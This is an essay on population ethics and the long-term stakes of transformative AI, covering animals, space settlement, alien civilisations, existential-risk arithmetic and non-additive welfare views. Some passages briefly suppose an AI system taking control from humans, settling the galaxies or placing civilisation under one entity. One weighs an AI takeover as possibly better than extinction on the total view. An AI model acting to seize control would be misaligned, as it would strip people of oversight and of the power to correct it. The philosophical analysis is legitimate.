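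Much therefore depends on whose values guide powerful AI, and on whether those values can still change. Eckerström Liedholm estimated in March 2026 that if AGI goes well for humans, there is about a 30% chance that it will also go well for animals. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they are no worse off than they are now, but for animals the balance of good and bad experiences has to be meaningfully better than today and positive overall. He thinks AGI that goes well for humans would most likely have values close to those of an average person today, and these values permit factory farming. If they became fixed, concern for animals could not spread.

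This argument depends on which human values an AI system would adopt. According to Our World in Data, surveys worldwide show that most people consider common farming practices unacceptable, even where people eat a lot of meat. An AI guided by what people say they approve of could treat animals much better than one guided by what people buy. Eckerström Liedholm puts more weight on behaviour. That seems reasonable for predicting what consumers will do, but less so for predicting what they would choose if better treatment cost them nothing.

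People also debated this question online in March 2026. A participant in the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), saw a small majority against the claim that AGI will probably go well for animals if it goes well for humans, with much uncertainty on both sides.

Even if the transition has enormous stakes for animals, a particular decision made today may not matter much. Lizka and West argue that we should give almost no weight to an action's effects after the transition unless there is a specific reason to expect them to be good. A company that promises to stop selling eggs from caged hens might not honour the promise, or even exist, in a transformed economy. One charity's model assumed that such commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years, and a rough adjustment for AI reduces this to 9. Lizka and West also reject the argument that a tiny chance of affecting a vast future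 justifies almost any attempt, because without a specific reason to expect good effects, the attempt could just as easily do harm.

One proposal is to give AI systems more concern for animals, which might have lasting effects but also carries risk. Eckerström Liedholm favours including animal welfare in the documents that guide AI behaviour, as Anthropic has done for its Claude models, but opposes trying to make an AI system maximise the welfare of all sentient beings. Tiny creatures are so numerous that such a system might accept the death of every human to improve the lives of marine copepods, crustaceans mostly a few millimetres long or less.

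### How far settlement could spread

Settling space could lead to populations far larger than those on Earth. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that the affectable universe, the part that something leaving Earth could ever reach, has about 20 billion galaxies containing 10²² stars. It is limited because space is expanding, so even light leaving Earth today would never reach places beyond a certain distance.

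Launching probes to reach that much of the universe might take only about six hours of the sun's energy output. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation could do it using technology that seems physically possible. It would take apart Mercury to build solar collectors around the sun, then use the energy to launch self-copying probes towards other galaxies, where each would build more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4.1 billion at 99% of it. The plan needs machines that can work and copy themselves without human help for billions of years, and nobody has built anything close to that.

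AI could provide the automation needed for space settlement and bring its start much closer. Forethought suggests that if AI causes explosive industrial growth, settlement beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades, and that what happens early on would determine who gets nearly all the resources anyone from Earth will ever have. If the first to arrive could keep what they claimed, a few people might end up controlling most of those resources. Dividing them equally among everyone alive would avoid that, but many shares would go to people who had no use for them or who used them to do harm.

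### Who would live there

Digital minds are the most likely to settle space, since a probe could carry them as data. If they can have welfare, they could make up nearly all welfare subjects in space. Eckerström Liedholm accepts that nearly all experiences after AGI might belong to simulated minds that resemble neither humans nor animals. In that case, we could infer little from what happens to animals about whether the future had gone well overall.

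Animals from Earth could also spread if people seed other planets with life or run simulations of animals. A single planet with as many wild fish as Earth would have at least ten trillion of them. If computer systems cannot have welfare, most welfare subjects in space could live in seeded ecosystems, and whether wild lives are good or bad would become one of the most important questions about settlement. This possibility especially worries people who prioritize preventing suffering, because the number of animals elsewhere could grow by far more than the number on Earth could fall.

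Settlement could also affect life that began elsewhere. Settlers might destroy it by breaking up its planet for materials, or accidentally introduce organisms that drive it extinct. If it included animals that suffered from diseases, settlers could also cure them. If this life were all microbes, it would probably have no welfare, and its loss would matter mainly to people who value life or nature for its own sake. If one star in a billion had a planet with animals, there would be ten trillion such planets within reach, but nobody knows whether the true number is anywhere near that or is zero.

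Forethought points out that some environmentalist and suffering-focused views would count widespread space settlement as a catastrophe, however people divided the resources. On those views, it might be best to leave most of the universe as a permanent nature reserve. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren one would see that reserve as an enormous waste.

### Would someone else use the resources anyway?

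Forethought calculates that, on views where value rises in proportion to resources, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The calculation assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. If other civilisations would, less value is lost by leaving those galaxies alone.

Let the value of our using all the reachable resources be 1. Suppose that without us, other civilisations would use a fraction f of them and create v times as much value per unit of resources as we would. They would then create a value of f × v, so our use adds only 1 − f × v. If f is 0.5 and v is 0.8, our use adds 0.6. If they would use all the resources as well as we would, our use adds nothing. If their use would be bad, v is negative and our use adds more than 1, because it also prevents harm. If f is 0.5 and v is −0.5,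 our use adds 1.25.

Estimates of f vary widely. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to explain why humans seem to have appeared early. Many stars will last far longer than the sun, so if advanced life can develop around them, most of it should arise long after today. They propose that expanding civilisations will fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Using a model based on this idea, they estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

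On this model, our share would be at most 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies, or 30 million. Our neighbours would probably take nearly all of those if we did not, so f would be close to 1. If v is 0.8, our using 30 million galaxies would add about as much value as using 6 million that nobody else would have taken. But the estimate depends on humans being unusually early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely suitable for advanced life, our early arrival is less surprising and the model has less to explain.

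Estimates of the number of civilisations in a galaxy usually multiply single best guesses for a series of factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) accounts for the uncertainty in each factor and reaches a very different picture. If there are nine factors, each 0.1, and 100 billion stars in a galaxy, we should expect 100 civilisations. If each factor is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100, but about a fifth of the time the galaxy has none. Using ranges based on the scientific literature, the paper finds a 39–85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Much of this comes from uncertainty about how easily life begins, so someone confident that it begins easily would get a lower figure.

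Other civilisations could reduce the expected stakes by half or more, but the stakes would be negligible only if we were nearly certain that such civilisations existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we are alone and could use all 20 billion galaxies, and a 50% chance that we live in the crowded universe that Hanson and colleagues describe. In expectation, our use would then add as much as using about 10 billion galaxies that would otherwise go unused, and nearly all of that comes from the case where we are alone. If the chance of being alone were 39%, the figure would be about 7.8 billion.

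v is harder to estimate, since nobody has observed another civilisation. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that our considered preferences probably depend partly on human culture and biology. Our descendants are then more likely than aliens to share them, so we should prefer that our descendants settle space. This is a good argument if value depends on what we would want after reflection. It is weaker if what is good does not depend on us, because beings who share our preferences could then still be wrong about what is good. The treatment of farmed animals gives some reason to doubt that humans will get this right.

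Forethought's view that the best uses of resources are far better than typical ones makes v even less certain. Suppose any civilisation has a 1% chance of finding a use worth 100 units per galaxy and otherwise manages only 1 unit. A galaxy's expected value is then about 2 units whether we or another civilisation settles it. Our settling it is better in expectation only if we have some reason to think we are more likely to find the best use.

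The replacement argument applies to only some AI outcomes. If AI causes human extinction and then stops working, other civilisations may take the resources we would have used. But an AI system that took control from humans might settle the galaxies we would have settled and keep other civilisations out. If its use of them were worth 0.3 on the scale where ours is worth 1, the difference in value between human and AI settlement would be 0.7. The number of other civilisations would not change this difference, because they would be excluded in both cases.

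## How much is at stake if every good life adds value?

On the total view, every life worth living makes the world better, however many others there are. The stakes of transformative AI therefore depend mostly on how many good lives the future could hold and how AI changes the chance that those lives will exist.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that stars are already giving off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use it to support good lives, so each year before space is settled, lives that could have been lived are lost. He estimates the loss for only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ humanlike minds at once, and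 the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, a century of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

Readers who doubt that computers could have experiences can use his more cautious calculation, in which each star supports ten billion biological humans. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, because most people think today's lives are, and a civilisation able to settle space could probably do at least as well. This is less obviously true of digital minds that companies build to work, or of animals that settlers take with them. He also assumes that value keeps adding up as the population grows and that a good life counts equally whenever it is lived, though he thinks his conclusion would hold even if both assumptions were weakened somewhat.

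Bostrom concludes that the total view favours safety over speed, even though these numbers seem to imply that we should develop technology as fast as possible. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, loses nearly all of it. If a civilisation could use its resources evenly over a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total, the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of risk. Bostrom says that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

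By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause in AI development would lose only one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than that. But this calculation includes only the lost time, not any disasters during the pause that advanced AI could have prevented.

### How many lives could the future hold?

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates the number of future lives in several scenarios, with and without digital minds. The table rounds these estimates to the nearest power of ten.

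| Where humanity's successors live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

For Earth, he assumes humanity will last about a million years, in line with other mammal species, with 11 billion lives a century. That gives about 100 trillion lives, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. For the Solar System, he uses the sun's whole output, about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, and a duration of 2.5 billion years, roughly midway between one million years and the five billion the sun has left. For the digital figures, he assumes that each mind needs 20 watts, like a human brain, and that 1% of the available sunlight powers these minds.

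Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰ lives in expectation. His scenarios seem to support a far higher number, since even a one-in-a-million chance of the largest would add 10⁴⁸ expected lives. The overall figure depends almost entirely on the probability one gives to the largest scenarios.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that a small chance of a very large future can greatly increase the expected number of future lives. Suppose our best guess is ten billion lives a century for a million years. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years makes the expected number about 100 times larger, whereas a 50% chance of no future lives only halves it. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, but they also test their argument with 10¹⁴, the figure for biological humans who never leave Earth.

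They use these numbers to defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Large numbers alone don't establish this, because the effects of most actions might fade or become impossible to predict. An action avoids that problem if it helps determine which of several very long-lasting states the world ends up in. Extinction is one such state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. AI could create others. A superintelligent system, or a dictator who controlled one, might shape the world for as long as civilisation lasted, because software can copy itself and does not age.

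### Calculating the stakes

On the total view, the expected value of making survival more likely is

Δp × N × w

where Δp is the change in the probability of survival, N is the expected number of future lives if humanity survives, and w is their average welfare. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a second term for actions that improve the future without making survival more likely.

The average welfare has to give more weight to futures with more lives. Suppose 10¹⁴ lives at welfare 10 and 10²⁴ lives at −1 are equally likely. Nearly all the expected lives are then at −1, but a simple average of the two welfare levels is 4.5, which makes survival look good.

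Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of that risk. On these figures, Δp, the increase in the probability of survival, is at least one in 100,000. If we use that minimum and assume that future lives have welfare 10, like the human lives in the earlier examples, we get the following results.

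| | Cautious case | Astronomical case |
|---|---|---|
| Change in survival probability | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected lives if humanity survives | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Average welfare | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain in units of welfare | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

For comparison, they estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000. At that price, a billion dollars would save 250,000 lives, worth 2.5 million units if each person gains a full 10 units. AI safety looks 4,000 times better than bednets in the cautious case and 40 trillion times better in the astronomical one.

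Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their AI figures. This matters in the cautious case because their other examples do less good than bednets there, slightly less for pandemic prevention and far less for further asteroid detection. But even if their AI estimate were 1,000 times too high, the AI spending would still do more good than bednets.

We can apply the total view to AI using the same numbers. Suppose AI raised the welfare of ten billion living people from 10 to 12, a gain of 20 billion units, but brought some risk of extinction. In the cautious case, where the future is worth 10¹⁵ units, the gain would justify a risk of at most one in 50,000. In the astronomical case, it would justify at most one in 500 trillion. On these figures, AI's benefits to people alive now matter far less than its effect on later lives. On the total view, it also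 doesn't matter whether those lives are human or digital, so an AI takeover could be much better than extinction if it led to a large population of happy digital minds.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, largely accepts the total view for the sake of argument and disputes the numbers. He argues that one mistake is to focus on the risk over all of history instead of the risk in each century. Bostrom (2013) imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, a total of 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point then seems to be worth 100 million lives.

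But humanity gets all those lives only if it survives ten million centuries in a row. For even a one-in-100-million chance of that, existential risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about this risk put it at 15–20% for this century alone. A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, most of which depends on later generations.

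Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false. If the risk in later centuries is already very low, a small cut in this century's risk does save a small share of a vast future. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how much risk will remain after this century.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model to show why this matters. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and r the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

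v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 times as much as one century. At 1% it is worth 99 times as much, and at 20% only 4 times. Thorstad applies the same idea to the estimates of biological lives.

| Where people live | Original estimate | 0.1% risk per century | 1% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
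| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10²² | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The figures for space err on the high side because they count the full population from the start. If settling the Milky Way took 1,000 centuries, the chance of surviving that long would be about 37% at a risk of 0.1% per century, one in 23,000 at 1%, and one in 10⁹⁷ at 20%.

The model also implies that reducing risk is no more valuable when risk is high. When risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected value of surviving is lower, and these effects cancel. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v ÷ r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk,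 and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

Growth in the value of later centuries makes reducing risk worth more, but this worth also falls more sharply as risk rises. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 5 million times v when the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5 times v when it is 20%.

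The cautious case changes a great deal if the risk of extinction stays at 20% every century. With ten billion lives a century, surviving this century then secures 50 billion expected lives instead of 100 trillion. The AI safety spending saves 500,000 expected lives, which makes it twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good. The extinction risk worth taking to raise living people's welfare from 10 to 12 rises from one in 50,000 to one in 25.

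Thorstad also criticises estimates that consider one danger and ignore the rest, since preventing one catastrophe achieves little if another soon follows. He considers a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. Under one model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, this would cost $18–50 per year of life saved. The cost rises to $7,100–20,000 if the total risk from all dangers is 20% per century, and to $35,000–100,000 if the programme reduces risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

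His remaining objection is that fewer people may live in a place than it could support. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20–30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That is less than a three-thousandth of the 10¹⁴ lives in the cautious case.

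Low birth rates may matter much less in a future with digital minds. Thorstad himself notes that digital populations designed to value expansion might come far closer than humans to the maximum population size. But demand for digital minds could still limit their numbers, as it does in Shiller's forecast.

### Could AI end the danger?

The constant-risk model leaves out the possibility that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If it is true, cutting today's risk helps humanity reach a long and safe future. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, in multiples of v.

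| Risk per century after the danger ends | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1. The hypothesis therefore makes a large difference only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

Thorstad doubts that this will happen, since the new technologies that make the present dangerous could become even more dangerous. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser or more united, but Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting everyone would give them at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, which he thinks is not enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less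 to them, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main risks come from technology, not consumption, and that each country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

AI might end the danger in a way these arguments do not consider. It could detect engineered diseases before they spread, or enforce treaties that governments would otherwise break. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets this aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. His case against expecting a short dangerous period is therefore incomplete where transformative AI is concerned.

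An entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe for millions of years could also keep a terrible regime in place for that long. If AI would end other dangers, delaying it does more harm than Bostrom's calculation suggests. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 5% risk of extinction per century. A ten-year pause then adds about half a percentage point of extinction risk, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

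### Is a 1% chance enough?

Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), argues that even an unlikely time of perils can keep the stakes high. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and thinks there is a 1% chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160)v, or about 1.7v. That is 17 times what the same cut would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

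Thorstad answers that even a 1% chance needs an argument. The hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall within a few centuries, to fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and to stay low for a million years or more. If each of these claims had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the hypothesis would have a one in 10,000 chance. He adds that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator torturing everyone for a very long time, so we still have to argue about which scenarios are more plausible. Relying on several small chances also shrinks the expected value quickly. If an outcome depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance, we have to divide its value by a million.

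The requirement that risk stay low for so long is less demanding than it sounds, because surviving many centuries would be evidence of low risk. Someone who thought the risk per century was constant, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, would give humanity about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a million centuries. That is small, but vastly higher than the chance if the risk were known to be 20% per century.

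In a comment on Thorstad's post, Yetter-Chappell replied that he had already made an exception for opposing scenarios that cancel out, and that he found the invented scenarios far less credible than a time of perils. He also pointed out that the paper he was criticising had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which does not make the hypothesis negligibly probable. He is right, but this does not show that its probability is as high as 1%.

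How probable the time of perils needs to be depends on how much value a safe future would contain. In the example with two dangerous centuries, a credence of about one in 1,600 is enough for the time of perils to contribute as much expected value as the constant-risk scenario. If the safe future instead held 10²⁴ lives, compared with ten billion in a century today, one in 16 trillion would be enough, though acting on such odds could be criticized as fanatical. Thorstad does not think it obvious that the probability is even close to one in 10¹⁵, which would be too low even for this larger future.

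## Do the stakes shrink on average, critical-level and diminishing-value views?

Astronomical stakes seem to come from adding up the value of a vast number of lives, so we might expect them to vanish on theories that don't add lives up. On the average view, it is no worse for ten billion people at welfare 10 to be the last generation if their successors would also have lived at 10. On a variable-value view, successors add little value once the population is large. Critical-level views do add lives up, but any life below the critical level lowers the total.

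The average view can even favour extinction. Suppose again that AI raises ten billion people from welfare 10 to 12, at some risk of losing 10¹⁴ future lives at welfare 10. If we count only these people and their possible successors, average welfare is 12 if these people die out and barely above 10 if they have successors. The result changes once we count the other beings who ever live.

### Lives that exist whatever we do

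Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use the term "background population" for the welfare subjects who exist whatever we choose, such as past people and animals, or beings too far away for us to affect. They prove that if the background population is large enough, the average view ranks our options the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is c, the average welfare of the background population.

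The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose there are Z background lives with average welfare c, and an option adds n lives with average welfare w. The overall average then changes by

n × (w − c) ÷ (n + Z)

The numerator of this fraction equals the value that a critical-level view gives to the n lives. The denominator differs between options only because n does, so if Z is far larger than any n, that difference hardly matters and the numerator determines which option is best.

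The example starts with ten billion people at welfare 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or add n new people at 1.5. With no background population, the first option gives an average of 2, while the second gives an average below 1.5 however large n is, so the average view always favours helping the people who already exist.

Now suppose there are also 10¹⁵ background lives with average welfare 0, and that n is 10¹², or a trillion. Helping the existing people gives an average of about 0.00002, and adding the new people gives about 0.0015, so adding people is now better. It raises the average almost exactly 150 times as much as helping does, which is the same ratio as between the two gains on the total view (the critical-level view with c at zero).

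The ranking can change with a much smaller background population. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for the size that guarantees agreement on the ranking, which in this example is about 3.4 billion lives at welfare 0. Agreement on how much better one option is than another requires a much larger background population.

Background lives also affect whether the average rises in the transition where AI raises ten billion humans from welfare 10 to 12 and creates 90 billion digital minds at 4. If we count only these lives, the average falls from 10 to 4.8. If we add about 14 billion or more background lives at welfare 0, the average rises. If the background population is very large and has an average welfare of 5, the transition lowers the average again, and it is also a loss on a critical-level view with a critical level of 5.

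Variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view, because in a large population they behave much like the average view. But there is no general formula for how large the background population must be, because the value of extra lives could level off at any population size. Many views that penalise inequality also converge, but on something like prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

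### How large is the background?

Tarsney and Thomas cautiously estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ wild mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any one time and a tenth of them died each year. If all vertebrates count, ten trillion animals alive at any one time over 500 million years, with the same death rate, give 5 × 10²⁰. Ten billion people a century for the next billion years would come to 10¹⁷.

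Earth's past population looks small beside a future of digital minds, which Bostrom estimates could include 10⁵² lives. But the whole universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilisations like ours are spread throughout it, more than 99% of them are beyond our influence, and the background population is larger than any future population we could create. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their count of past animals, because nobody knows whether other civilisations exist.

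In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) calculate what such backgrounds imply for human survival. In their example, we can either raise the average welfare of ten billion living people from 1 to 1.5, or make it more likely that 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2 will follow them. The chance of survival starts at 50%, and the background has an average welfare of 0. The table shows how much the chance of survival must rise to equal the value of the benefit to the living.

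| View | Background lives | Rise in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 25 percentage points |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 8,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in 40 million |
| Critical level of 0 | Any number | 1 in 40 million |

With no background, helping the living noticeably raises the average only if they turn out to be the last generation. There is a 50% chance of that, and the average would then rise by 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.25. Survival raises the average by about 1, from 1 to 2, so increasing the chance of survival by 25 percentage points is worth the same.

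With 10¹³ background lives, the benefit to the living raises the average by only 0.0005 if they are the last generation, or 0.00025 in expectation. The 10¹⁷ future people still far outnumber everyone else, so survival raises the average by nearly 2. With 10²⁰ background lives, both effects are tiny, but the effect of survival is 40 million times larger.

The middle case shows that the average view still differs from the total view. When the future is much larger than the background, making it larger still has almost no effect on the average, so the size of the background limits how much survival matters. Suppose there are 10⁵² future lives at welfare 2 and a background of 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates at 0. By the same method, the benefit to the living is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by about one in 400 billion. On the total view, the equivalent rise is about 10³¹ times smaller.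 The stakes of survival are therefore far smaller on the average view than on the total view, but still enormous compared with anything we could do for people alive now.

When the future population is smaller than the background population, the average and total views nearly agree. In the example where AI raises living people's welfare from 10 to 12 and puts 10¹⁴ future lives at risk, adding a background of 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals at welfare 0 moves the average view from favouring extinction to allowing a risk of about one in 50,000, the same as the total view.

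These calculations assume that an average utilitarian should maximise expected average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas say they have no compelling argument for that rule, but no other rule has won wide acceptance. The calculations also depend on c, the background's average welfare, which is even less certain. If most background lives are those of small animals that die young, c is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If most belong to advanced civilisations, c could be almost anything. If those civilisations average 20 and our descendants would average 10, our survival would lower the average, and the same reasoning that made survival extremely important would imply that it is extremely bad.

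### Can we leave the background out?

It seems odd that the lives of prehistoric mice should affect what we do about AI. We could avoid this by applying the average view only to beings we could still affect, which excludes the past and most of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this restriction gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that it can give people who hold the same theory conflicting aims.

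Suppose Ann must now create either one being at welfare 0, who will live and die before Ben chooses, or one at −1, who will live afterwards. Ben then creates either three beings at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the being at 0, Ben ignores it because it is in his past, and he creates the single being at 6. If she creates the being at −1, Ben has to include it in his average, so he creates the three beings, for an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. Ann counts all of these lives, so she gets an average of 3 if she creates the being at 0 and 3.5 if she creates the one at −1, and she chooses the latter. Both Ann and Ben would have preferred the being at 0 followed by the three at 5.

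They add that many beings not yet born are also background, because most decisions barely change how many wild animals will live over the next century or how well they will fare. This is true of a choice between two charities, but it is less convincing for transformative AI, which could greatly change wild animals' numbers and lives.

Another proposal is to add up the average welfare of each generation instead of averaging over everyone who ever lives. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that this makes the welfare of ancient Egyptians irrelevant but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem to have nothing to do with it.

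We could also keep the background but give simple animals less weight. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a human, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested for illustration, and mice represent all mammals, the background falls to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and cortical neuron count reduces it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the number of humans alive today. Tarsney and Thomas note that past humans alone outnumber living humans by more than ten to one.

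That last comparison supports them less than the others do. If only humans count, and the 100 billion people who have already died had an average welfare of 1, the table's benefit to the living would be worth a rise of about 2.3 percentage points in the chance of survival. Survival would matter about eleven times as much as with no background, but far less than on the total view. The result for the average view therefore depends heavily on whether animals count, unless there are many civilisations elsewhere.

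People who accept the average view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion may not welcome this result, because with a large background population at welfare 0, adding enough barely good lives is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. If the background's average is slightly negative, even adding enough slightly miserable lives is better. Tarsney and Thomas also point out that someone could exploit the view. If people in another galaxy wanted us to act like total utilitarians, they could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send us proof, which would pull the background's average towards zero.

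### When a vast digital population makes things worse

On a critical-level view, adding people at the same average welfare makes an outcome better if that average is above the critical level and worse if it is below. Newberry estimated 10⁴⁵ digital lives for the Milky Way. With a critical level of 5, that population is worth 10⁴⁵ units if its average welfare is 6 and −10⁴⁵ if it is 4, even though lives at 4 are worth living. The stakes are nearly as large as on the total view, but whether we should want this future or try to prevent it depends on a difference of two units in average welfare.

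A large digital population can also outweigh what AI does for humans. With a critical level of 5, raising ten billion humans from welfare 10 to 12 adds 20 billion units of value, and each digital mind at welfare 4 subtracts one. The transition is therefore a net loss if it creates more than 20 billion such minds.

For the same reason, reducing the risk of extinction can do harm. In Greaves and MacAskill's cautious case, with 10¹⁴ future lives at welfare 10, spending a billion dollars on AI safety is worth 10 billion units on the total view. It is worth 5 billion if the critical level is 5, and −2 billion if the critical level is 12.

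Designers of digital minds could avoid this problem by making fewer minds with better lives. If the same resources could support 45 billion minds at welfare 8 instead of 90 billion at welfare 4, total welfare would be the same, but with a critical level of 5, the value of creating them would be 135 billion units instead of −90 billion.

Someone who holds a critical-level view for its own sake has to choose the level by moral argument, but on the average view the level depends on the average welfare of background lives, which we may never know. Adding a population of digital minds at welfare 4 could be an improvement if most background lives belong to mice and fish, and a disaster if most belong to flourishing aliens.

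### When copies add less and less

All of these views give the same value to a trillion different lives as to a trillion copies of one life, if their welfare is the same. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, treats this as a mistake. It compares a world of very good and very different lives with one in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first world. Many people find the varied world better, but most theories imply that the world of copies is better.

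Two common principles lead to that result. The first, called Pareto, is that making people better off without harming anyone is always good. On this principle, raising everyone in the varied world to the welfare level of its best-off person would be an improvement. The second is that only welfare levels matter. The improved world has the same number of people at each welfare level as the world of copies, so on this principle the two are equally good. If both principles hold, the world of copies is better than the original varied world. Digital minds would make this a practical issue, because a civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and fill galaxies with copies of it.

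One argument for valuing variety is that few people would choose to relive their single best moment forever over having many different wonderful experiences, even if they could never get bored. Another compares experiences with works of art: making Michelangelo's David for the first time seems to have a value that making the thousandth replica lacks. Sceptics can answer that variety only seems valuable in itself because it usually helps people learn and enjoy their lives.

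The Saturation View treats possible experiences as points on a map, with similar ones close together. Each good experience adds to the total at its own point and at nearby points in proportion to its welfare. But the value of a region rises more and more slowly as its total grows, and never exceeds a ceiling. The value of the world is the sum over all regions.

A simplified version in the draft uses a three-by-three map of squares. The eight outer squares represent kinds of experience that can be very good, and the central square represents experiences that are barely good or bad. Each very good experience spreads its welfare evenly over its own square and the adjacent ones, which is six squares in total if its own is in the middle of an edge. A square with x units of welfare is worth x ÷ (x + 1), so no square can be worth more than 1. The table compares putting all the welfare into one such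 kind of experience with dividing it equally among all eight.

| Total welfare | Value with one kind | Value with eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

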